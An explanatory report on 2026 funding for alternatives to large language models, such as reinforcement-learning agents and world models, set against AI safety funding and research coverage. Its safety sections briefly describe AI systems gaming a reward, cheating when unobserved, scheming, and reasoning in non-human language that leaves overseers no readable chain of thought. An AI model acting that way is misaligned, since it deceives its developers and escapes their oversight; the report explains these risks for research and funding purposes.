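# Funding for alternatives to large language models, and how far AI safety research covers them

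## What counts as an alternative paradigm

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to predict very large amounts of human-made data, mostly text, before its developers adjust it with further training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An alternative paradigm is a fundamentally different way of building AI, in which the system's abilities do not come mainly from predicting text that people wrote. Candidates include agents that learn by trial and error, models that predict how a scene will change, systems for reasoning about three-dimensional space, and algorithms and chips inspired by the brain.

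Many of the people behind these systems hope that one of them will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans do, or to something more advanced. Some people who are not critics of language models also take the possibility of a new paradigm seriously. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from inside Google DeepMind, lists "technological paradigm shifts" as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models and more data, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

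Investors, governments and foundations now fund several approaches to building AI, while most safety research deals with only one, large language models. That focus could be a mistake if the first dangerous AI is not a language model and existing safety work is useless on it, but not if the work carries over or the other approaches have too little chance of succeeding to justify safety funding. Where the money goes, what carries over and what funders should do are separate questions, and a reader can accept an answer to one while disputing another. Answering any of them requires a way to tell a different approach from a language model with an unfamiliar name.

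### Language models and the safety work on them

Developers of large language models first collect text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the probability of a whole sequence, p(x₀, …, xₙ), as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁). After every batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The network learns grammar, facts and patterns of human argument because they help it predict. At this point it will continue any text, helpful or not. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want, then apply reinforcement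 learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Safety research on these models mostly concerns alignment, making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend, and ways of noticing when it does not. Some researchers test behaviour, for example by putting a model in a mock office where it could cheat unobserved and recording what it does. Others look inside the network for patterns of activity that go with particular concepts, or deliberately train a bad habit into a model and see whether colleagues can find it. Researchers can also read the intermediate steps that current models write out in words before they answer, called the "chain of thought". In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan say the chain of thought lets developers see into a model's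 reasoning and watch for scheming and deception, and they want the field to preserve that access.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. A language model undergoes RL late in training, after it has learned a great deal from text, whereas an RL-first agent gets most of its abilities and behaviour from RL. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that David Silver started after heading reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, is trying to reach superintelligence this way. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, counts it among the "neolabs", the press's word for AI research companies started in the past two years or so, many of them by former staff of the leading labs. The term refers to who started a company and when, not to what it is building.

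The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. Kahn likens the process to operant conditioning in psychology. A familiar example of such conditioning is giving a dog a biscuit whenever it sits. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on its task and everything it has observed so far. In Zhu's formulation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over all the steps of a task, so a step that brings no reward can still be the right one. For that reason, many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. For example, a place near the front of a queue has high value even though the person standing there has received nothing yet.

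Safety researchers distinguish two ways this goes wrong. One is specification gaming, in which the reward measures the wrong thing and a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want. For example, a father who wants a tidy bedroom promises his daughter a pound if the floor is clear by six, and she pushes everything under the bed.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose an owner rewards a dog for bringing in the newspaper from the doorstep, and for months the newspaper is the only thing there. The dog could learn to bring in the paper or to bring in whatever is on the step. Both earn the same reward, so the owner can't tell which the dog has learned until something else is left there. A better reward would not have helped, but training with other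 objects on the step might have. Language models can fail through either a wrong reward or a misgeneralised goal, since they also go through a reinforcement stage.

### Learning to predict the world

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. People use the term loosely for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, as Zhu complains. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies these models by what they predict and how they use actions. A model may predict the video frames themselves or only an internal summary of them, called a latent representation. It may predict from passive observation, predict the result of a given action, or run in a loop that takes in new actions and observations as it goes.

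Atlas is an image-generating model from the company World Labs. According to its announcement, *Atlas* (2026), it can take one photograph and generate views of the scene from other angles, making up the parts not shown, and it can output up to a minute of video along a camera path the user designs. World Labs (2026) has since agreed to join the chipmaker AMD and expects to complete the deal by the end of the year.

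Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, takes the latent approach. It argues that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so a model that must generate all of it wastes effort. The clearest example of the approach is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun helped to build while he was at Meta. The network was trained on video clips with some patches hidden. An encoder turned the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor guessed the numbers that would represent the hidden patches. Training compared those guesses with the actual numbers for the patches and did not require the model to generate pixels, so it can follow a moving object without having to place every leaf on a tree.

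The model could satisfy this objective perfectly with an encoder that turned every clip into the same numbers, but it would then be useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues took the target numbers from a slowly changing averaged copy of the encoder and blocked the training signal from adjusting that copy directly.

They then trained a further predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, so that the model could predict the effects of an arm's movements. They gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it searched for actions whose predicted outcome was close to that picture in the latent space, replanning as new observations came in. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, with no training data from those laboratories and no reward. World modelling is therefore distinct from RL, though the two combine well. Zhu describes agents that train by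 RL on experience simulated by a world model, so they avoid much of the expensive practice in the real environment.

Whether a system uses a transformer is a poor test of whether it is an alternative to language models. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, in which each piece of the input can draw on information from the other pieces, and some of these systems use it too. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Yet V-JEPA 2 uses transformers for its encoder, its predictor and the part that forecasts the robot's movements. World Labs calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" and says it builds up a context from its inputs much as an LLM does. A developer could also replace the transformer with some other network, train it on the same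 text, and still have a language model.

Asking whether a system contains a world model is no better a test, because a language model may have one of sorts, even if it is patchy. Text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, and Zhu points to language models that showed signs of an internal representation of the board game Othello after training on records of the game. Zhu adds that skill at predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate forecasts of what an unfamiliar action would do.

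### Brain-like algorithms and neuromorphic chips

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that runs learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Neuromorphic hardware, which already exists, consists of chips that borrow physical principles from nervous systems, chiefly to save energy, for instance by computing with brief pulses as neurons do. In principle, an engineer could run a language model on a neuromorphic chip, or a brain-like algorithm on ordinary graphics processors. A new chip is not by itself a new paradigm, because a paradigm depends on what a system learns from, what it is trained to do and whether it keeps learning in use.

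### Four questions for sorting systems

Four questions classify these systems better than network design or company labels, which are poor guides. Each question concerns something that at least part of current safety research relies on.

One criterion is whether a system's ability comes from human text, as a language model's mostly does. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in Ineffable, describes Silver's aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". The difference is one of proportion, because a language model would move towards the RL-first end if its developers kept enlarging its reinforcement stage. World models are hard to classify for another reason. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, a good part of it YouTube tutorials, so its training data included an enormous amount of human behaviour without the words. Atlas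 was trained on text from the start, along with images, video and 3D data.

Does the system reason or answer in language? It can do one without the other. Assran and colleagues joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the pair answered questions about videos as well as any system of its size at the time, but the words came from the language model. Silver and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton also expect agents to stop thinking in human language. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their claim that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist, using non-human languages". Such an agent would leave no chain of thought for people to read.

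One criterion is whether the system is a network that learns by gradient descent, with internals that researchers can read. World models closely resemble language models in this respect. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder, trained a small extra network on its internal activations, and could tell which action a clip showed 77.3% of the time on a standard test of motion understanding. This shows that researchers can extract information about actions from the encoder, which is far short of reading a plan or a goal. A brain-like system might not use gradient descent at all, and no one knows how readable its internals would be.

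One test of an alternative paradigm is whether its weights stay fixed after release. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in World Labs, describes today's frontier models as frozen once training ends. A chatbot can still draw on last week's conversation from stored notes, with its weights unchanged. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed want systems to keep learning after release. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about their company Oak Lab, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Sutton considers it "totally curable". If he is right, a system may change enough after a safety test that the results no longer describe it.

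| System | Ability from human text? | Reasons or answers in language? | Gradient-trained, readable network? | Weights fixed after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current language model | Mostly | Both | Yes, in part | Yes |
| RL-first agent | Little or none | It need not | Probably | No, if it learns continuously as Ineffable and Oak Lab intend |
| Latent-prediction world model (V-JEPA 2) | No, from video | Only when joined to a language model | Yes, in part | Yes |
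| Video-generating world model (Atlas) | Partly | Accepts text, answers in images and 3D | Probably | Normally |
| Brain-like system (hypothetical) | Probably not at first | Unknown | Uncertain | Probably not |

Some alternatives are much more like language models than others. For V-JEPA 2, the answers to the last two questions are the same as for a language model, while for a brain-like system all four answers might differ.

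The questions also shorten investors' lists of new paradigms. Radical Ventures names six that the neolabs are pursuing: world models, reinforcement learning, continual learning, recursive self-improvement, diffusion and energy-based models. Brain-like AI is not among them. A diffusion model for text produces a whole block at once and refines it, whereas most models write one token at a time. If it learned from human text and answers in words, it is still a language model. Energy-based models score complete candidate solutions against a set of constraints. This describes how a system searches for an answer, but not what it learned from. Recursive self-improvement is a way of searching for recipes for building AI, and could arrive at any of them. Continual learning is the hardest to classify. A language model that kept updating its weights would not count as an alternative paradigm, since its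 abilities would still come mostly from human text, but anyone who had tested it before release would have to test it again.

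## Who funds the alternatives, and with how much

Between January and 5 December 2026, investors put at least $3.6 billion into companies that are clearly building an alternative to language models. The total is about $16.8 billion if it includes companies that may be building one but have not published enough for outsiders to tell. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised about $81 billion in a single share offering in November.

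Nearly all the money for alternatives is venture capital. A startup raises it by selling new shares in a series of rounds, usually a seed round followed by a Series A, a Series B and so on. The amount raised is cash the company can spend. The valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, calculated by multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares. It can be given before the new cash is added (pre-money) or after (post-money). Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs, for example, raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Its post-money valuation was therefore $4.53 billion, and the new investors got about 23% of the company (1.03 / 4.53).

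The totals include only closed rounds, because reporters often hear of a round while the company is still negotiating, when the terms can change or the deal can collapse. The totals count cash raised, not valuations.

### The rounds of 2026

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Paradigm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption Labs | 4 February | $50m | Undisclosed | Emergence Capital Partners (lead) | Borderline: adapts a large model while in use | Closed |
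| World Labs | 18 February | $1bn | – | Autodesk ($200m), AMD, Nvidia | World model | Closed |
| AMI Labs | 10 March | $1.03bn | $3.5bn pre-money | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions (joint leads) | World model | Closed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | $1.1bn | About $5bn | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Google | RL-first agent | Closed |
| Prometheus | 11 June | $12bn | $41bn | JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch, Jeff Bezos | Undisclosed | Closed |
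| Odyssey | 17 June | $310m | $1.45bn | Natural Capital (lead) | World model | Closed |
| Aether AI | 19 June | $20m | – | – | World model | Closed |
| Oak Lab | July (launch) | – | – | – | RL-first agent | – |
| Accelerated Understanding | 25 August (launch) | Undisclosed | – | Undisclosed | World model for physics | – |
| Emulate | 17 September | Up to $700m | $3bn or $3.7bn pre-money | Index and Lightspeed (expected leads) | World model | In talks |
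| Physical Intelligence | 28 October | At least $1bn | About $20bn | – | Borderline: robotics | In talks |
| Embo | 23 November | $110m | – | Andreessen Horowitz (lead) | World model with RL | Closed |
| Discovery Loop | 2 December | $1.2bn | Undisclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures (joint leads) | Undisclosed | Closed |

Three of these companies raised about a billion dollars each in less than ten weeks. World Labs (2026), founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, announced its round in February. It had previously raised about $230 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Autodesk, which makes engineering software, put in a fifth of the new money to prepare for a research collaboration. AMD, which World Labs is now due to join, also invested in the round.

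AMI Labs followed in March, when it was less than three months old. Jeff Bezos's investment office was one of its five joint lead investors (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Nvidia and Samsung also invested (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Kahn reports that Ineffable's round in April was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe.

Three smaller closed rounds also went to world models. Odyssey raised $310 million in a Series B (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Embo is developing software to control robots and employs people who worked on Dreamer, a well-known series of agents that practise inside a learned world model (Embo, 2026). Aether AI, which is also starting with robots, raised $20 million (Dina, 2026, *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*). Its founder,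 Biwei Huang, studies causality at the University of California, San Diego.

Three people from Google DeepMind's world-model team founded Emulate in August. By mid-September the company was in advanced talks to raise $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. The *Financial Times* gave its pre-money valuation as $3.7 billion and Bloomberg gave it as $3 billion. The difference equals the planned round, so both may have heard of the same deal and one may have reported the post-money figure. If the round closes in full, it will add a fifth to the narrow total.

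Other companies in talks with investors would add less to the total, or may not belong in it. The Information reported that One World AI had approached investors for $100 million and Dream Labs for tens of millions, both to build world models. Physical Intelligence, covered in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), builds AI for robots. It may not belong because robotics is an application, and a robot can run on a model trained mostly on text.

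Richard Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in July. He calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The totals include no money for Keen, Oak Lab or Stanhope AI, which works on brain-inspired AI, so anything these three raised in 2026 would increase the totals. They also leave out Unconventional AI because it designs computing hardware.

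### A narrow total and a broad one

The narrow total covers companies whose systems, as they describe them, get most of their ability from something other than human text. That is the most useful of the four sorting questions here, because a company's early announcements seldom reveal whether its network will be readable or its weights fixed. In billions of dollars, the closed rounds of Ineffable, AMI Labs, World Labs, Odyssey, Embo and Aether come to:

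1.10 + 1.03 + 1.00 + 0.31 + 0.11 + 0.02 = 3.57

World-model companies account for $2.47 billion of this total, or 69%, and Ineffable accounts for the rest. None of the total comes from companies building brain-like AI. World Labs is the most debatable inclusion, because Atlas learned partly from text. Without World Labs, the total would be $2.57 billion. Accelerated Understanding would qualify if it published a figure, because its model learned to predict physical phenomena.

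The broad total adds Prometheus, Discovery Loop and Adaption Labs:

3.57 + 12.00 + 1.20 + 0.05 = 16.82

Prometheus makes up 71% of that. Jeff Bezos runs the company with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive, and they want to build what they call an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that would shorten the path from designing a jet engine or a chip to making it. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) reports that they will not explain how they train it, though they acknowledge that there is no internet-sized body of manufacturing data to learn from.

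Prometheus may belong among the alternatives. Bezos and Bajaj told Hoffman (2026, *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*) that their data came from the laws of physics and from manufacturers' test results, and that they created most of it themselves. A person familiar with the work told Fortune (2025) that the company's systems needed to learn from real-world trial and error as well as from digital data. But Prometheus could do all this by training an existing language model further on engineering data, in which case much of the system's ability would still come from text. If it is building an alternative, the narrow total is $15.57 billion, more than four times the total without it.

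The case for including Discovery Loop is weaker. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August with three long-time colleagues. Dean writes in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company's agents have run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models and infrastructure, but he does not describe the models. Agents that write code are nearly always language models, so Discovery Loop probably depends on them now, though its search for improvements could still lead it to a different approach.

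Adaption Labs has the weakest claim of the three to being an alternative, but its $50 million barely affects the total. Its founder, Sara Hooker, wants models that keep adapting without expensive retraining. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes one of her methods, in which a system picks from a collection of small trained add-ons to shape a large model's answer. The company calls its approach "gradient-free", but the term describes how the system adapts, not how the large model was trained. The large model's weights don't change, and if it learned from text, the whole system is still a language model.

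Both totals leave out several of the best-known neolabs. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has published too little about its methods to be classified. Fortune reported that it had raised $3 billion by November 2025, so that money would fall outside the 2026 count anyway. Recursive Superintelligence's name suggests AI that improves itself, which could lead to any paradigm.

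Counting every neolab as an alternative would badly overstate the money going to new paradigms. Thinking Machines, for example, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, looks like a language-model developer. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models, and has launched its first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus Raises $12B to Build 'Artificial General Engineer'*. It raised $2 billion in 2025, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports negotiations for at least $1 billion more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

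### Against mainstream money

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. The proceeds and the two ratios work out as follows:

- Anthropic's offering: 980 million × $83 = $81.34 billion
- Narrow total: 3.57 / 81.34 = 4.4%, or $1 for every $22.80 that Anthropic raised
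- Broad total: 16.82 / 81.34 = 20.7%, or $1 for every $4.84

Counting a longer period does not change the comparison much. Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in a Series A before 2026. Adding that and Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion to the broad total gives $26.02 billion, which is 32% of what Anthropic raised from one sale of shares.

The comparison is weak because Anthropic is a mature company with customers, while most of the alternatives are in their first year or two, when companies raise less. It also sets many companies against one unusually large event. All private investment in AI is a fairer denominator. *How much money is going into AI*, from the tracker AIAIAI.FYI, uses quarterly figures from Crunchbase, a database of startup funding. It gives $242 billion, $143.5 billion and $102 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, a total of $487.5 billion. The tracker estimated the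 second-quarter figure from Crunchbase's finding that AI received more than 70% of that quarter's startup funding.

Only rounds that closed by the end of September belong in the matching numerator. Taking out Embo leaves a narrow total of $3.46 billion, and taking out Discovery Loop as well leaves a broad total of $15.51 billion. The shares are then:

- Narrow: 3.46 / 487.5 = 0.7%
- Broad: 15.51 / 487.5 = 3.2%

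These percentages somewhat understate the alternatives' share, because the denominator includes medical startups, office software and much else unrelated to competing paradigms. Excluding those would probably not change the order of magnitude.

Established companies also spend heavily from their own revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $496.7 billion over the same nine months, according to AIAIAI.FYI, much of it on data centres. At their third-quarter pace of $201.9 billion, the four companies spend the equivalent of the narrow total in about 39 hours. Their filings do not separate AI from other computing. Some of the AI spending goes to alternatives, including V-JEPA 2, which Meta funded, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a world model that turns a text prompt into an interactive 3D environment. The startup totals do not include this work. The large laboratories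 may well spend more on alternatives than some of the startups in the table, but nobody outside them can say how much.

### Why investors pay

One reason is that investors think very few people could make a new paradigm work. Bacudo (2026), in *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m*, sees Ineffable's round as a sign of strong investor appetite for companies built around a few famous researchers. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, long before he started the company. Discovery Loop had 43 employees when it announced its $1.2 billion seed round, or about $28 million per employee. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) treats the price as a judgement on the founders' pedigree.

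Prometheus once tried to recruit such founders. In late 2024 Bajaj began discussing a collaboration with Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, and her husband Benedikt Jenik, who had already started Accelerated Understanding. Their offer letter, which Reuters saw, proposed a 35% stake for the couple and a joint salary of $1 million that would double after three months, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026). They turned it down.

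If investors are mainly backing people, however, their money is poor evidence about methods. Silver's record shows that he is very good at reinforcement learning in games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the same approach will produce general intelligence. A neolab that ran into trouble with its new paradigm could also switch to language models and keep the money, and researchers can leave, as Sutton left Keen. LeCun and Li, who run companies with their own approaches, have both backed Discovery Loop, so even committed advocates of one paradigm will fund a company that has not named its paradigm.

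Investors may also see a small stake as a cheap option, paying a limited amount now for a claim on a very large gain if language models turn out not to be the best route. A rough calculation shows how small a chance of success they would need to break even. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. If AMI Labs will either reach that value or be worth nothing, someone who bought in at its post-money valuation of $4.53 billion would break even on average with a chance of success of 4.53 / 1,750, or 0.26%.

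Real investors need better odds than that, because later funding rounds dilute their stake and they have to wait for their return. If dilution halves the stake and they want a return of 20% a year for ten years, which multiplies the money by 6.2, they need a 3.2% chance (0.26% × 2 × 6.2). An investor could therefore believe AMI Labs will almost certainly fail to match Anthropic and still have good reason to invest.

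Investors can also profit from partial success, so they need to believe even less in order to invest. World Labs already has a product, Marble, which generates 3D worlds for people to use, and Autodesk has a clear interest in 3D software. Investors in Embo can profit if it makes better robots. None of these investors has to think that world models will lead to AGI. A billion-dollar round is good evidence that a team will be able to run large experiments, but weak evidence that it will build the first dangerous AI.

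The option can also be expensive. Prometheus is valued at $41 billion, so it would have to reach $410 billion for its latest investors to make ten times their money, even with no further dilution. GeekWire (2026) reports that Bezos defended the size of the round by citing the cost of computing and of creating specialised training data. Hoffman gives the critics' explanation, that Bezos may be using his influence to draw in institutions that are afraid of missing out on AI. So little has been published about the system that outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

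Hooker gave a more direct reason to fund alternatives, telling Kahn in February that the industry was "seeing saturation in the architecture" and that most laboratories would stop quadrupling the size of their models each year. Language models have improved quickly since then, which weakens the case for expecting them to stall. An investor who doesn't expect them to stall could still want a cheaper system, or one that keeps learning while in use.

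Chip and cloud companies have their own motive to invest, because startups can spend the money on their products. If a chipmaker invests $100 million in a startup that then spends $60 million of it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker gets most of its cash back as revenue and keeps the shares. Similarly, Amazon invested in Odyssey's round, and Odyssey named Amazon Web Services its preferred cloud provider on the same day. An Amazon vice-president told Dotson that world models were "one of the most demanding workloads in AI", so their developers are likely to buy a lot of cloud computing. Accelerated Understanding gets its hardware directly from partners that Anandkumar declined to name.

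Each of the five largest rounds in the narrow total had at least one chip or cloud company as an investor. Nvidia took part in four of them, which together raised $3.24 billion, or 91% of the narrow total. Its own contributions are not public, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the money will return to Nvidia as sales. If a large part does, the headline figures overstate independent investors' confidence in the alternatives.

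This can't be the main explanation, though. Natural Capital, which led Odyssey's round, and Andreessen Horowitz, which led Embo's, are investment firms with no chips to sell, as are AMI Labs' five lead investors. The sums are also too small to add much to a supplier's revenue. Even if the companies in the narrow total spent everything they raised on hardware, that would be less than 2% of what the four big technology companies spent in the third quarter alone. Suppliers are more likely to be looking for future customers, and they will do well under any paradigm that needs a lot of computing.

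Google develops Gemini, one of the leading language models, but it also funds alternatives. It invested in Ineffable, its parent company Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, and Alphabet's venture arm GV invested in Odyssey. If one of these companies overtakes Gemini, Alphabet will own part of that company.

### State and charitable money

Two British public bodies invested in Ineffable's $1.1 billion round. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested $20 million, or 1.8% of the round. Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, also bought shares but keeps the amount confidential. It typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. If it invested £10 million, the two investments together would be roughly 3% of the round. The $1.1 billion already includes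 both, so they don't increase the totals.

Computing time may be worth more to these companies than the share purchases. Sovereign AI offers Ineffable access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. The UK government has given six startups, including Odyssey, time on the same network. In return, the fund gets first refusal on future investments in some of them. The government has not published a value for this time.

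Ministers present the Ineffable investment as industrial policy. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she wanted Britain to be "an AI maker", and Bacudo traces the spending to a long-standing worry that British companies move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers. The British Business Bank made nine AI investments in twelve months, including one in the self-driving company Wayve. The bank's stake in Ineffable is better evidence that the state wants to keep Silver in London than that officials have judged reinforcement learning better than language models.

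US intelligence agencies have an indirect interest in world models through IQT (In-Q-Tel), a non-profit investor that finds technology for them. IQT invested an undisclosed sum in Odyssey's funding round.

Both totals exclude charitable spending on brain-inspired AI because it does not buy shares. The Astera Institute funds such work, and the Thousand Brains Project has its own backers. The totals also leave out direct government research programmes, including any in China, Japan and the European Union. Brain-like approaches therefore receive a larger share of the money than the zero recorded in the narrow total.

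## Where AI safety money goes

Philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly half of what investors put into clear alternatives to language models. Hardly any of the research these funders pay for is about those alternatives. Judging by a published list of the field's research agendas, about 2.5% of technical safety researchers worked on other kinds of AI in 2025.

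### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field), but not biosecurity.

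The table uses Coefficient's own figure for 2025 and otherwise follows Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher, at $409 million, because it includes everything in two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures cover |
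|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | $1bn | Commitments, some of them spread over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", including biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for other donors; 2026 is a target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for 2026 that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare |
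| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | Pooled donations, largely for safety and governance in Europe and Asia; 2026 is a target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m | $64m | All causes, mostly AI; 2026 is the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round of a new joint fund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Time-sensitive grants; both figures are estimates |
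| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic safety research; 2026 is an estimate |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1m | $4m | Small grants to individuals and new projects |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR and Manifund | $6m | $29m | Mostly small grants |
| Total | $0.51bn | $1.85bn | Includes some double counting |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Jaan Tallinn of Skype, recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates, based on the websites of all 89 recipients, that about $29 million of this went to AI. The estimate ranges from $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how organisations that work in several areas are counted. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, and the main round grew to $63.13 million.

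The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5 million to $6 million a year. It gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Most of its remaining $3.7 million went to applicants through Lightcone Commons, and the rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, spent its 2025 money on 27 academic projects. It closed three more calls for safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November, so its 2026 figure could be very inaccurate.

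Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but nobody has published how much each put in. The total in the table excludes the fund because it is not an annual budget and some of its money would be counted twice. Nvidia has promised computing time, which it values at $250 million, to British research on the safety of AI agents over five years. The total excludes this as well.

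The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Outsiders estimate that effort in staff numbers rather than dollars. The most useful estimates are in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research. It estimates that more than 500 people do the ordinary work of making language models behave better after their initial training. That one activity may employ almost as many people as some estimates give for the whole field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, although a commenter pointed out that it had missed dozens of organisations.

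### Testing the 90% estimate

The usual figure for how much AI safety research concerns language models comes from Steven Byrnes, who wrote in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that "90%+ of AGI safety and alignment researchers are focused on LLMs". He gave this as the reason his own work, on how to make brain-like AI safe, is a lonely pursuit. Byrnes is a physicist by training and, according to his profile, a research fellow at the Astera Institute.

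Byrnes made this informal judgement in a post about something else and gave no count. He knows the small group working on alternatives better than almost anyone, but he also has a reason to notice how small it is.

The *Shallow review* makes a rough check possible. It divides technical safety into research agendas and gives most of them an estimated number of full-time staff. An estimate is usually a range, such as 10–50, and Arb's researchers spent only about two hours on each entry. The 56 agendas with estimates, from the everyday training of models to tests for knowledge of biological weapons, can be sorted by this rule:

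- An agenda is LLM-specific if its description assumes a language model, or if more than half of its listed papers and posts study one.
- It is aimed at an alternative if its main subject is a system whose abilities would not come mainly from human text, or one running on a different kind of hardware.
- Otherwise it is paradigm-neutral.

The rule concerns what researchers study now. Whether their methods would work on something else is a separate matter.

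| Category | Agendas | Researchers (midpoints) | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-specific | 34 | 1,875 | 86% |
| Paradigm-neutral | 19 | 243 | 11% |
| Aimed at an alternative | 3 | 54 | 2.5% |

The three agendas aimed at alternatives to large language models are the safety of reinforcement learning (20–70 people), brain-like AGI (1–5) and High-Actuation Spaces (1–10). High-Actuation Spaces is a mathematical project motivated by the worry that today's tools would fail on neuromorphic chips. The neutral group is mostly theory, such as work on how several AIs would bargain with one another.

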